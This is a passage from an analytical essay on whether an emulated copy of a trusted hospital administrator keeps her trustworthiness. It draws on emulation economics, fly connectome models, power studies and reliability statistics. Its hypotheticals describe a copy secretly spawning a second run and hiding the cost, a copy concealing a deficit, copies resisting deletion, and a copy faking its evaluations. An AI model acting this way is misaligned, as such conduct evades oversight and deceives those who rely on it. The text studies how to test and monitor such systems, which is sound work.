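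Keeping the rule for everything also has a drawback. Mara wants to go on living, which has never cost the hospital anything. A faithful copy would also want to go on living, but on servers that the hospital pays for from a budget the copy controls. An honest copy would declare the conflict of interest, and the board could let someone else decide how much to spend on servers.

### Copies that give themselves up

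Self-concern might also become rarer among emulations even if nobody edits it. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Part of Shulman's argument is about productivity. Suppose Mara's copy is at its sharpest after a good night's sleep. An employer could save that state, start a new run from it for each short task and delete the run when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over for jobs that take less than an hour. The employer could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Copies that cared about their own survival would try to escape, while members of a self-sacrificing group would agree to be deleted. Some might regard deletion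 as no worse than forgetting a night out, and others might accept it as a soldier accepts death for her country.

Shulman expects employers in a competitive market to keep making copies until wages barely cover the cost of the hardware. Even a modest advantage could then determine which copies could afford to run. If self-sacrificing copies began as 1 per cent of the population and their numbers grew 10 per cent faster each month than everyone else's, they would be the majority in about four years. With an advantage of 1 per cent a month, it would take about 38 years.

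The economist Robin Hanson doubts that sharing values would be a large advantage. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains. Emulations could agree to the terms of their lives before they were created, for instance that a copy starts with certain resources and ends when it can't pay to keep running. They would need property rights anyway, as protection against copies of other people, and extending those rights to copies of the same person would take little extra effort. Sharing values also has drawbacks. Copies that learn different jobs may be impossible to merge, so a group that keeps returning to one saved state loses much of what its members learn. Hanson accepts that selection would favor people who take such deals peacefully to some extent, but probably far less than devotion to a group would require.

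Hanson's remedy suits the quarrel over the house. Before the scan, Mara could sign an agreement that she keeps the house and the copy gets half her savings and a salary. Both would remember signing it, and if the scan is good, both would care about keeping promises, so nobody's values would have to change. An agreement to be deleted is harder to rely on, because a copy that accepted it might feel differently an hour later. An employer could still enforce it, but then the copy would die against its will, and employers who disliked that would look for originals who didn't mind deletion.

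In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, which draws mainly on Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, Oesterheld also expects selection against people unwilling to make short-lived copies. He thinks that if competition were strong enough and human nature flexible enough, emulations would probably still want at least one of their copies to survive, but wouldn't much mind losing any particular one. They might come to see the whole clan of copies as what matters morally, much as some people care more about preserving a species than about individual animals. He also lists reasons to expect that emulations would identify strongly with their jobs and be content with little leisure. But he warns that such arguments should shift anyone's probabilities by single percentage points at most, and he expects more regulation than Hanson does.

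We can only guess how large the effect would be, but it wouldn't depend on bad scanning. Even if every emulation were a perfect copy, most could still end up being copies of people who never much minded the idea of being deleted. Mara's copy, for example, might keep all her values and still be unable to find work.

### When the scan destroys the original

If the scan kills Mara, only her copy remembers planting the pear tree, and only her heirs can compete with it for the house. Whether Mara would count this as keeping her home depends on the kind of selfishness she had. Armstrong distinguishes two kinds. A physically selfish agent gets no value from a world in which only her copy exists. A psychologically selfish agent cares about whichever of them exists if there is only one, but only about herself if both exist. So if Mara is psychologically selfish, destructive scanning removes the rivalry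 between her and her copy. If she is physically selfish, then by her own values she has lost her home to someone else who has her memories.

On the target reading, a copy that outlives the original person is more like her executor. It can sell her house to the family she would have chosen, but it can't help her keep it.

The rivalry returns as soon as somebody starts a second run. Shulman distinguishes "copy-descendants", who come after a person, from "copy-siblings", who share an ancestor. Someone can regard a single successor as herself without caring especially about a sibling. He suggests that even a person who cared only about her own successors would want them to care about one another. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, she will probably get more of what she wants if each cares about the other as much as about itself. Mara could ask for this before the scan, but under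 the rule it would change her values, because she has never cared about anyone else as much as herself.

Siblings, two runs started from the same file in the same second, may find their quarrel harder to settle than Mara and her copy would. While Mara is alive, the obvious convention is that the original keeps what she had. The siblings can't use that convention because neither of them is the original.

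*Replication Ethics* (2017) notes that Derek Parfit imagined duplicates living on in the same world, among the original person's friends and lovers. It adds that this could be unpleasantly uncanny for everyone, though having two successors is still not the same as having none. Unlike Parfit's duplicates, software copies could each have their own simulated house, with its own pear tree. That might satisfy a copy that wanted somewhere familiar to live, but not one that wanted the actual house. The copies would also still have to share computing time.

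The board could avoid most of this by allowing only one run at a time, but it would still need to plan for accidents. Suppose a server fails, the technicians restore the copy from a backup, and they then discover that the old run is still working on another machine. Each run remembers signing a contract that says "I will be the only administrator", and each will tell the board to switch the other one off. Because "I" could refer to either run, the contract should identify the administrator by serial number.

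## Can any standard reach situations the original never faced?

When two runs of Mara's copy each tell the board to switch the other off, her record is little help, because she was never in that position. The board learned to trust her by watching her work in one body, at the same pace as the people around her. A copy's life would differ from hers in at least six ways.

| New condition | Closest thing in Mara's life | What her life lacked |
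|---|---|---|
| Running faster than everyone else | Waiting weeks for a builder's quote | At a hundred times human speed, an hour's wait for any reply would feel like four days |
| Being copied and restarted | Hearing the same request from several departments | Someone could try a thousand wordings on restored copies and use the one that worked |
| Lacking the old body | A long illness | Hunger, tiredness and a racing heart might be crude imitations, or absent |
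| Being open to editing | Medication | An engineer could change a particular attitude directly |
| Holding unusual power | Control of a hospital budget | Nobody around the copy might think fast enough to check its work |
| Knowing that it is a copy | Nothing very close | Everything |

Restarting matters partly because it helps attackers. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) tested networks that detect approaching objects, including one built from fly wiring. The networks became robust to the disturbances they had trained on but remained vulnerable to disturbances designed against them. These are small vision networks, but a copy of Mara that resists ordinary flattery as well as she did might still give in to a message that someone had optimised against her brain.

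### What would Mara have done?

The obvious way to extend the standards to new situations is to count the copy as having kept Mara's values if it does what she would have done given the same inputs.

This works better than one might expect. The board could have given Mara more power. Psychologists could have convinced her that she was an emulation. They could have imitated the experience of running at high speed by shutting her in an office where every reply took four days. None of this happened, but her living brain could have received those inputs, so there is some fact about how she would probably have reacted. The board may not know that fact, just as it doesn't know how she would have handled the insurer's overpayment.

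Other conditions have no human equivalent. No nerve could carry live figures from twenty departments into Mara's brain at once. An edit changes the brain itself rather than its inputs. And Mara would have died long before reaching 300 years in the job, so there is literally nothing she would have done after that long.

For a more useful answer, we have to imagine a brain like Mara's that could cope with the new condition, and there may be several. Suppose two teams build copies of her that never need to sleep. In one copy, tiredness builds up for as long as Mara ever stayed awake, then holds steady. In the other, it builds up for just as long, then goes away. Both copies match everything she ever did. Two weeks into a negotiation with a supplier, the tired copy signs a poor contract and the fresh one holds out. No fact about Mara determines which copy did what she would have done, because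 she would have fallen asleep long before.

The board could avoid many of these cases by giving the copy a nearly human life, with normal speed, a night's sleep and one screen, but this would make the emulation much less useful. Otherwise, the best basis for claiming that the copy is still like Mara is that its response comes from the same process as hers did, since her conduct can't provide the comparison.

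### If every part is right

The argument from mechanism starts from the fact that Mara's responses result from how her brain cells behave and affect one another. If each modeled cell responds as the real cell would, and the cells are connected as hers were, the whole model should respond as her brain would, including to inputs she never received.

The argument is attractive because a situation can be new to a person even when her neurons receive the same kinds of signals as before. If Mara learned that she is a copy, the news would be unlike any she had heard, but most of her neurons would probably receive ordinary patterns of firing, like those produced by other bad news.

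An emulation should do better than a digital twin in situations the original never faced. Linssen and Koene illustrate why by comparing two ways of forecasting the weather, one using statistics about previous days and the other simulating air currents. Both might be right about tomorrow, but Linssen and Koene expect detailed models of mechanisms to generalise better to conditions nobody adjusted them for. They add that no model is guaranteed to work outside the range its builders intended.

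Fruit-fly models provide the best evidence so far that this kind of generalising happens. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used their model to predict the effect of a little-understood group of taste neurons. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that they would inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions.

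Their overall success rate of 91 per cent depends partly on one large screen, in which the team activated 106 types of neuron to see which made the fly extend its proboscis. The model was right about 95 per cent of the time in this screen, but most types did nothing, so always predicting no effect would have been right about 87 per cent of the time. Without the screen, the overall success rate falls to 84 per cent.

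Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, put a similar model with 172,433 neurons in a simulated body. They did not adjust the settings from Shiu's model for the new tasks. The virtual fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they shuffled the connections but kept the number of connections for each neuron the same, it reached 18 per cent. However, a hand-written rule determined which way the fly turned, and the wiring determined only how attractive the odour was.

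### Where the argument breaks

The argument assumes that the model has all the parts that matter. Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose roles in behaviour biologists already knew, and only seven fully passed. In one failure, the signal for an emergency take-off never reached the muscle neuron. In a real fly, the cell that sends this signal connects to the muscle neuron partly through electrical contacts, which the wiring map omits. The signal got through once the team added a connection by hand.

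A more worrying failure involved steering. In a living fly, activating certain neurons on one side turns the fly towards that side, partly by reducing ongoing activity in the leg circuits. The model's neurons, like those in Shiu's, are silent at rest, so there was nothing to reduce, and the virtual fly turned the wrong way. With some background input from the smell receptors, activating one of these neuron types on either side turned the fly the right way. So leaving something out of a model can reverse a response as well as weaken it. Shiu and colleagues suspect that silent neurons caused some of their model's mistakes too.

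Parts can also have faults that don't matter until the task changes. When a fly smells something, 5 to 10 per cent of the neurons that encode odours in its memory centre respond. In the model built by Minnick and colleagues, 68 per cent did. The virtual fly still found its way to odours almost perfectly, and the fault only became serious when the team added learning. A fly should learn to avoid an odour that accompanies punishment. In this model, none of 20 flies approached the odour after training, even if it had been absent during the punishment. When the team cut the strength of one class of connection to 15 per cent, all 20 flies punished without the odour still approached it, and none of the 20 punished with it did.

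A board that had tested only navigation would have approved the faulty fly. Mara's copy might similarly handle the hospital's existing departments just as she did, but then learn the wrong lesson from its first serious mistake as a copy.

Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, also taught a fly model to avoid odours. After training, the neurons that promote approach fired at 0.3 spikes a second in response to the punished odour instead of 11.3, while their response to another odour changed little. The model then learned to avoid a second odour and kept most of the first memory. But Asis had to write the learning rule, inject the punishment signal, reverse the effect of 44 neurons and multiply the strength of one set of connections by eight. The adjusted model fully reproduced 8 of 13 earlier results from Shiu.

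Leaving out connections of fewer than five synapses changed how the two memories interacted. Without those connections, learning the second odour weakened the first memory 2.3 times as much as an equal period without training. With them, it weakened the memory 0.67 times as much. The comparison used one run of each version, so the exact figures may not be reliable. Still, the board would want to know whether new experiences would weaken what Mara had learned, and the answer could depend on a setting chosen to save computing time.

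Small errors can also have large effects. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained models of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. The models could hold a direction to within about 1.6 degrees, but changing the strength of every connection by 1 per cent raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. Models also failed when moved to another reconstruction of the same fly's brain.

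These circuits were unusually fragile because training had tuned them finely. Training them with added noise made them sturdier but less precise. Living brains continually adjust their connections, so they are probably less fragile. But an emulation has that protection only if its builders model the adjustments correctly.

Slow processes are the easiest to miss. One of the neurons that Shiu and colleagues' model got wrong seems to work through neuropeptides, chemical signals that can act over longer distances and times than ordinary synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings of whole-brain activity usually last minutes to hours, too short to show how a brain changes over a year. Hormones could cause similar trouble. Suppose technicians scan Mara on the morning of a dangerous operation and hold the copy's stress hormones at the level they find. The copy might do well in its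 first week of tests, since Mara worked well under pressure, but it would never calm down.

### Checking neurons instead of people

Since nobody can compare the copy with Mara in every new situation, technicians might compare small pieces of the model with small pieces of brain. Yudkowsky (2016) suggests a version of this in *Faithful simulation*. He imagines asking an advanced AI to upload someone and wants a definition of "accurate enough" that would stop the upload from going mad. He would prefer the AI to test its methods on individual neurons, synapses and circuits up to about two cortical columns (small neighbouring blocks of the brain's outer layer), and infer from those that the whole brain would work. The alternative of running millions of trial brains for ten seconds each might amount to creating and killing millions of people.

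This has an advantage that Yudkowsky doesn't mention, which is that technicians could test tissue under conditions a person can't go through. They could stimulate it in patterns no sense organ produces, or bathe it in unusual mixtures of hormones, and see whether the model still matched its behavior. That would test the parts beyond anything in Mara's life, although tissue in a dish may not behave as it would in a head.

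Yudkowsky himself points out the main weakness, which is that small errors can add up. If every simulated synapse released slightly too much serotonin, the upload could become a psychopath, even though each error might look harmless. Suppose a neuron receives 10,000 equally strong inputs, and each is wrong by about 1 per cent. If the errors are random and independent, the total will be wrong by only about 0.01 per cent, but if they all point the same way, it will be wrong by the full 1 per cent, which was enough to ruin the fly's compass. So the technicians need to check both how large the errors are and whether they share a direction.

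Circuits can also interact over distances that a small sample doesn't cover. Minnick and colleagues silenced three types of neuron separately and found effects that, added together, would leave 46 per cent of the odour-encoding neurons active. When they silenced all three types at once, only 25 per cent stayed active. So two changes that each pass a local test might fail when combined.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested looking at the whole system instead. A model would be adequate if a judge as capable as its builder found it hard to distinguish the model from the original by their inputs and outputs. This test is demanding when Mara has left answers to compare, but in a situation she could never have faced, the judge has nothing to compare the copy's answers with.

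### What power does to people

Even a copy that is accurate in every part may behave differently from the original because its situation is different. Of the new conditions it might face, unusual power is the one with the most evidence from humans, but much of that evidence is weaker than commonly believed.

In Philip Zimbardo's 1971 prison experiment at Stanford, students played guards and prisoners. Some of the guards became abusive, and Zimbardo stopped the study after six days. He concluded that the situation had changed ordinary young men. But Thibault Le Texier showed from the archives, in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), that the organisers had told the guards what sort of regime to create. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam did not coach the guards in this way when they ran a prison study with 15 men for the BBC. Their guards were reluctant to use their authority,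 and the prisoners overthrew them.

Many later experiments tried to make people feel powerful by having them write about a time they had power over someone. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues then asked participants to draw a capital E on their foreheads. Thirty-three per cent of those who had written about having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of those who had written about someone having power over them. The study had only 57 participants, and Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten well-known findings at 20 universities, didn't reproduce the effect.

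Experiments that give people actual control over money are more relevant to Mara's board. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by making the group as a whole worse off. Among 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more freedom to choose did this more often. In a second experiment with 240 people, those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but having power still made them behave worse over time. Both experiments came from the same team and lasted only for a game, which is much shorter than a career.

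Character may still affect how people respond to power. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, had students take points from a shared pool that would be worth nothing if they took too many. After writing about having power, students who cared less about being moral took about 7.5 points each, and those who cared more took about 5.5. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5, so on these figures power made some people greedier and others more restrained. However, the study used the same kind of writing exercise as the forehead experiment, so it needs an independent replication.

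Together, the studies make it reasonable to expect that power will change how some people behave, but they don't show how much it would change Mara. The board could learn more by giving her extra authority before the scan and then increasing the copy's authority in small steps.

Losing a body might also change a person, as Linssen and Koene expect, but nobody has measured this. It could happen even if the copy has no faults. For example, Mara eats in the hospital canteen, where the porters tell her what is going wrong. A copy that doesn't need lunch has little reason to go there, and after a few years it may care less about the porters.

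### Copying errors and faithful responses

Suppose the copy runs at a hundred times human speed, and everyone goes home at six on Friday evening and returns at eight on Monday morning. The copy experiences more than eight months alone. By Monday it has started a second run of itself for company, paid for it from the ward budget and hidden the cost.

The technicians may have made the copy's fear of isolation too strong. Or the copy may be accurate, and Mara would have done something equally desperate after eight months in an empty office. Both explanations fit what the board sees on Monday. If the technicians made an error, the model needs repair, but if the copy responded as Mara would have, a more accurate scan would only reproduce that response more reliably.

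The board could check for an error by repeating the weekend with more detailed versions of the model, the method Linssen and Koene would use to choose the model's settings. If the copy stops stealing in the more detailed versions, an error probably caused the theft. If it steals in every version, the response may be faithful, though every version could be missing the same hormone. The board could also put emulations of other people through the same weekend. If most of them broke down, it should suspect that the weekend's conditions were the cause. But each repetition would subject an emulation to eight months of isolation.

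A faithful copy that stole under these conditions would pass any test of whether it matched Mara. It would have made the choice she would have made, by the same process. She might be horrified to hear about it, but she had never been alone for eight months. The board would be wrong to assume that her honesty, which it had seen only in ordinary conditions, would survive extraordinary ones.

The simplest remedy is to slow the copy down or pause it whenever nobody is there to talk to it. The board could instead ask engineers to remove its need for company so that it could work through weekends without distress. But that need is part of why Mara visits the wards, and an administrator who never missed people might stop going.

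## Which standard does the safety argument need?

If engineers removed the copy's need for company, it would resemble Mara less but might be safer to leave alone over a weekend. So the board can't assume the most faithful copy is the safest, and has to work out how much likeness the safety argument needs. Premise 2 was that the copy keeps whatever made Mara trustworthy, and premise 3 was that what it kept still governs its conduct in its new circumstances.

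### What each standard does for the premises

The same-choices standard comes closest to supporting both premises. If the copy chose as Mara would in every situation, including those that only emulations face, it would be as trustworthy as she would have been in them. But the board can test only some situations, and most of those will come from her old job. Good results in those tests are decent evidence for premise 2 but weak evidence for premise 3. Both premises can also be true of a copy that fails this standard, such as one that never approves a request unread.

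Reflective endorsement supports less of premise 2 than it seems to. Mara was trustworthy partly because of her self-control and habits, and a copy could share all her considered values but lack both. The premises also don't require Mara and the copy to agree on everything. If Mara decided after a year's thought that the hospital should treat tourists for free, and the copy decided that it shouldn't, neither would falsify the accounts over it.

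Mara's approval doesn't make premise 2 true, since she might welcome a copy that is trustworthy for reasons of its own. She might also reject a copy that satisfies both premises, because reading her old emails has made her dislike her own vanity. Her opinion on premise 3 is only as reliable as the information she is given, and nobody can tell her how the copy behaves when it holds power if nobody has yet seen it do so.

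The range-of-paths standard looks better suited to premise 3 because it is about later life, but a copy could meet it perfectly and still be much riskier to employ than Mara. On the probability reading, a copy that meets the standard is no more likely than Mara to go wrong in a given stretch of experience. But the board cares about the risk per calendar year, and a faster copy has more experience in each year. Suppose Mara had a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning ruthless in any decade. A copy running a hundred times faster would live through a hundred such decades in ten calendar years, so its chance of turning ruthless in that time would be about 1 in 100, a hundred times Mara's.

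The safety argument needs only the traits that matter for the job to survive, which is less than the four standards demand. But those traits also have to keep working in conditions Mara never met. The standards don't require this as they stand, and no version that the board could check would be enough.

### Six copies

The table gives the verdict on six copies under each standard. "Safe" means safe to trust with the job the board plans to give it. The verdicts assume the judge knows the facts in the first column, which a real board often wouldn't.

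| Copy | Same choices | Reflective endorsement | Hypothetical approval | Range of paths | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a ruthless person | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | Passes | No |
| Kinder copy that the original welcomes | Fails | Probably fails | Passes | Fails, unless she was likely to soften | Probably |
| Same convictions, weaker self-control | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | No |
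| Matches on every test, changes under power as the original wouldn't have | Fails, but passes the tests | Fails if power changes its convictions | Fails, if she knows about the change | Fails | No |
| Turned by experiences that would have turned the original | Passes | Passes, if she has the same experiences | Fails | Passes, if her life might have included them | No |
| Faithful copy competing for the original's estate | Depends on what "mine" refers to | Depends on what "mine" refers to | Probably fails | Depends on what "mine" refers to | For the hospital, probably; for the original, no |

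The ruthless person's copy is dangerous because premise 1 was false from the start. He might refuse to approve it, but only because he wouldn't want a rival as ruthless as himself.

With the kinder copy, premise 2 may be false and the conclusion still true. The board then can't rely on Mara's record to trust the copy, but it has no new reason to distrust it. It should treat the copy like a promising applicant with no references. Kindness can also be unsafe, since a copy that hates to upset people might protect a pharmacist whose mistakes are hurting patients.

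The copy that experience has made dishonest is the most awkward case. Suppose it gives the board honest warnings about money for three years, the board ignores them all, and in the fourth year the copy hides a deficit. Mara would have done the same if she had been ignored. The board had overestimated how far her honesty went, and it never found out because it happened to listen to her. A better scan wouldn't have prevented the deception, but listening to the copy might have.

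A copy that sues Mara for her house may still be completely honest with the hospital's money, so the board could consider it safe even if Mara does not. The board has promised its patients a well-run hospital but has promised Mara nothing about her house, though it might feel it owed her such a promise if it had paid for the scan.

The copies in the two remaining rows, one with weak self-control and one that changes under power, are unsafe because they differ from Mara. A test that covers a wide enough range of choices would detect both, and the only difficulty is making the range wide enough.

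Hypothetical approval gives the most sensible results in the table. Mara would approve of the kinder copy and reject the weak-willed one, the turned one and, if she were told how power had changed it, the fourth one. The standard works in these cases because Mara is a decent person who cares about the hospital. It offers no protection in the first row, where the original is the danger.

### No worse than the original

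Many differences between Mara and her copy wouldn't bother anyone. The copy might hold its meetings at eight instead of nine, or prefer blue chairs in the waiting room. A one-sided standard would ignore these and require only that the copy be no worse than Mara where harm is possible. If h is a harmful act available in situation s, then for every such act and situation

C(h | s) ≤ M(h | s) + δ,

where C and M are again the probabilities for the copy and for Mara, and δ is a small margin. The same-choices standard limits differences in both directions, but this one limits only increases in harm.

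Medical researchers do something similar when they test whether a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an old one. They have to choose how much worse is acceptable. The European Union's medicines regulator, the EMA, says they must justify this margin for each clinical context, because no rule covers them all.

British law sets a minimum safety standard for self-driving cars. *Statement of safety principles* (2024), a section of the Automated Vehicles Act, requires ministers to write safety principles so that these cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A car doesn't have to brake or change lanes as any particular driver would.

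The comparison has to cover each kind of harm separately, because an average can hide one serious lapse. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned ministers of a similar problem with overall comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers.

The ruthless person's copy still meets the one-sided standard when compared with the original, though, because it is no worse than he is. The copy that hid the deficit also meets it if the comparison is with Mara after the same three years. To exclude both copies, the board would have to compare them with a fixed benchmark, such as a careful and competent administrator. That would be a sensible change, but a copy could then meet the standard without resembling Mara.

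One objection is that someone has to decide what counts as worse. Suppose the copy closes a village clinic and spends the money on kidney transplants. Some people will call that a harm and others a good decision. Nearly every choice about a hospital budget leaves some patient worse off, so "where harm is possible" applies to most of the copy's decisions. Whoever decides which of them are harmful and which are matters of taste will rely on their own values.

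Ministers have also had trouble choosing a safety standard for self-driving cars. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, describes how the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, asked people to choose among three standards: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. Everyone agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56 per cent of respondents were in favour and 39 per cent against, and many wanted to know what the phrase meant.

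A defender of the one-sided standard can reply that the board needs agreement only on a short list of forbidden acts. For Mara's copy, the list might be:

- giving the board false accounts
- secretly moving money to itself or its friends
- disabling or deceiving the auditors
- starting, editing or deleting copies without permission
- resisting a pause

People who disagree strongly about the clinic and the kidneys could probably agree on this list quickly. The list also excludes the ruthless copy and the one that hid the deficit. Under it, the copy that wants the house may go to court but may not bribe the auditors. The consultation paper offers some support for this approach. In workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport, people found it easy to describe careful driving as a set of behaviours and tended not to use statistics or outcomes.

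The list won't cover everything. A copy that never did anything would pass, so the board would need to add a few duties, such as paying the nurses on time. Some words would need interpreting, such as whether an optimistic forecast counts as a false account. The copy could also ruin the hospital through bad decisions that break no rule. Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, expects that society would need a long list of rules about what emulations may do with abilities such as copying themselves, unless it banned those abilities outright or made emulations give up something, such as mental privacy, to use them. A long list would bring back many of the disagreements that a short one avoids. For one administrator with auditors, a short list seems a reasonable minimum, with ordinary management dealing with the rest.

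### The evidence for a rare failure

Suppose the board wants to be fairly sure that the copy will do something on the list no more than once in 100,000 opportunities. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A rate high enough to make that chance less than 5 per cent is one the board can reasonably rule out. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives roughly

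p ≈ 3/n.

If n trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a formula statisticians call the rule of three. For a bound of 1 in 100,000, the board needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the board needs about 474,000 trials in all.

Emulation makes that many trials conceivable. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on work with Shulman, Salamon imagines testing one person repeatedly, restarting them from the beginning each time, though she says that moral objections might prevent it. If each trial took an hour of the copy's time, 300,000 trials would put the copy through 34 years of testing, which is a lot even for someone who forgets each hour. At a hundred times human speed, the trials would take about four months.

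Mara's own record is tiny by comparison. If she had one chance a month to steal undetected over 25 years and never took it, her 300 clean trials put an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the probability that she would steal when given such a chance. The board trusted her for other reasons, including what it knew about people in general. It doesn't know whether Mara's probability of stealing was as low as 1 in 100,000, so it can't show that the copy is no worse than her at that level.

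The strength of a clean result depends on how well the testers looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a report that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the board's auditors would notice only half of the copy's frauds, the board needs 600,000 trials instead of 300,000 to support the same bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that in drug trials the rule also applies within subgroups. Likewise, if only 3,000 of the copy's trials gave it unusual power, the bound for those conditions is 1 in 1,000, however well it did in the other 297,000.

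The trials must also resemble the real job. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), which covers software for aircraft and other critical uses, stresses that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the software will meet in operation. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. Their follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), observes that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test set-up and about whatever judges the results now matter more. The board would have both doubts, because the copy might realise that the hospital was simulated and the judge might miss a clever fraud. If the board thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its set-up is worthless, a million more trials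 in the same set-up won't remove that doubt.

In their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini also worked out how much an observer with no prior opinion can learn from a perfect record. After a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. Anyone who wants to be much more confident than that has to begin with good reasons for confidence. In one of their examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, has to believe nearly that much before testing starts.

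This makes the safety argument useful even if the board adopts a list that doesn't mention Mara. Even before testing begins, the copy's likeness to a trustworthy person is a reason to expect few failures. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend using such background knowledge openly when a study finds no failures, and warn that deliberate caution can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the copy passes 3,000 trials, and the board knows that human administrators fail about once in 2,000. The upper bound on the copy's failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so a cautious board would hire a human. But if the board began by thinking every failure rate equally likely, its best estimate for the copy would be about 1 in 3,000, which is better than the human rate. Another common way of representing ignorance gives 1 in 6,000, and Winkler and colleagues point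 out that such differences can lead to conflicting decisions.

But background knowledge needs its own evidence. If a company has scanned ten people and all ten copies turned out well, the formula Littlewood and Strigini use to judge a development method by its record gives the next scan a 1 in 12 chance of failure. That is encouraging, but still far above 1 in 100,000.

### Copies fail together

All these calculations assume independent trials. The board could easily break that assumption by writing 300 scenarios and restarting the copy a thousand times in each. If failure depends mostly on the scenario, the board has run something closer to 300 trials than 300,000, and its upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 100.

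Copies in use have the same problem. Suppose a thousand hospitals employ copies of Mara, and each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, there is about a 1 in 100 chance each day that at least one copy fails, and it will almost always be only one. If every copy has the same weakness and receives the same email, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each day that all thousand fail at once. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a health service can cope with one failed copy much more easily than with a thousand at once.

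Having a second copy of Mara check the first may add no safety. If each copy fails once in 100,000 opportunities and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in ten billion. But if they have the same fault and see the same papers, they could fail together once in 100,000 opportunities, as often as one copy fails alone.

Even a copy of someone else is less independent than it looks. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, call it unrealistic to assume that different versions of a system will fail independently. One reason is that some problems are hard for everybody. Suppose 1 situation in 100 is hard, and that Mara's copy and her deputy's copy each fail in a random tenth of the hard situations and never in the easy ones. Each then fails once in 1,000 situations. If their failures were independent, both would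 fail together once in a million. They actually fail together once in 10,000, because both fail only in the hard situations. The deputy's copy is still well worth having, but it makes a joint failure only ten times rarer than a failure by Mara's copy alone.

### One standard or four jobs

Each of the four standards leads to a bad verdict somewhere in the table, so it may be better for the board to use each one for the purpose it suits best, and to assign those purposes before anyone sees the results, than to choose a single standard. A single standard would be easy to explain, though, and nobody could rescue a bad copy by finding another standard that it passed.

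Regulators already divide the assessment of self-driving cars into separate tasks. Under the scheme the Department for Transport describes, officials approve the vehicle's technical design, decide whether it can drive itself safely and legally, and then monitor it in use. Ministers must also assess the whole fleet's performance every year.

The board could judge Mara's copy by its choices when deciding whether to release it. The copy would first have to avoid everything on the forbidden list, in conditions as close as possible to the real job. It would then have to make high-stakes decisions reasonably close to Mara's. Differences over minor matters, such as chairs and meeting times, wouldn't count.

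After release, technicians could use the range of paths to set alarms. They would check whether the copy's priorities had changed since the scan by more than a person's usually do with that much experience. The Dutch surveys found that some people's priorities change a lot in a decade, so an alarm that is too sensitive would go off for many ordinary people. An alarm should lead to an investigation rather than a dismissal.

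Approval suits deliberate edits. If engineers want to reduce the copy's need for company, they could ask Mara, or start the copy from the state saved at the scan and ask it. Her agreement wouldn't make the edit safe. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure. So an edited copy would have to repeat most of its release tests. Fewer edits may be needed than people expect. Wyeth suggests in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* that an emulation could become more capable by writing ordinary software tools that work for reasons it understands, and he thinks it would stay aligned if it did.

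Endorsement would help technicians diagnose changes in the copy. If it starts to favour Mara's friends more than she did, they could ask what it thinks of the habit. If it is ashamed, they should look for a problem with self-control. If it defends the habit, its values or beliefs may have changed. But people can fluently defend opinions they never held, so the technicians should use the answer only to decide where to look first.

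The standards will sometimes conflict. Mara might dislike a copy that has passed every release test, or the copy might sincerely endorse something on the forbidden list. The board needs a rule for these conflicts in advance, and the simplest is that a forbidden act leads to a pause regardless of the other standards.

Four good results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a copy that had stopped minding deception could fake all four. The board therefore needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the copy's word, such as bank records and direct comparisons between pieces of the model and pieces of brain.

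### One copy, many copies, and the lesser risk

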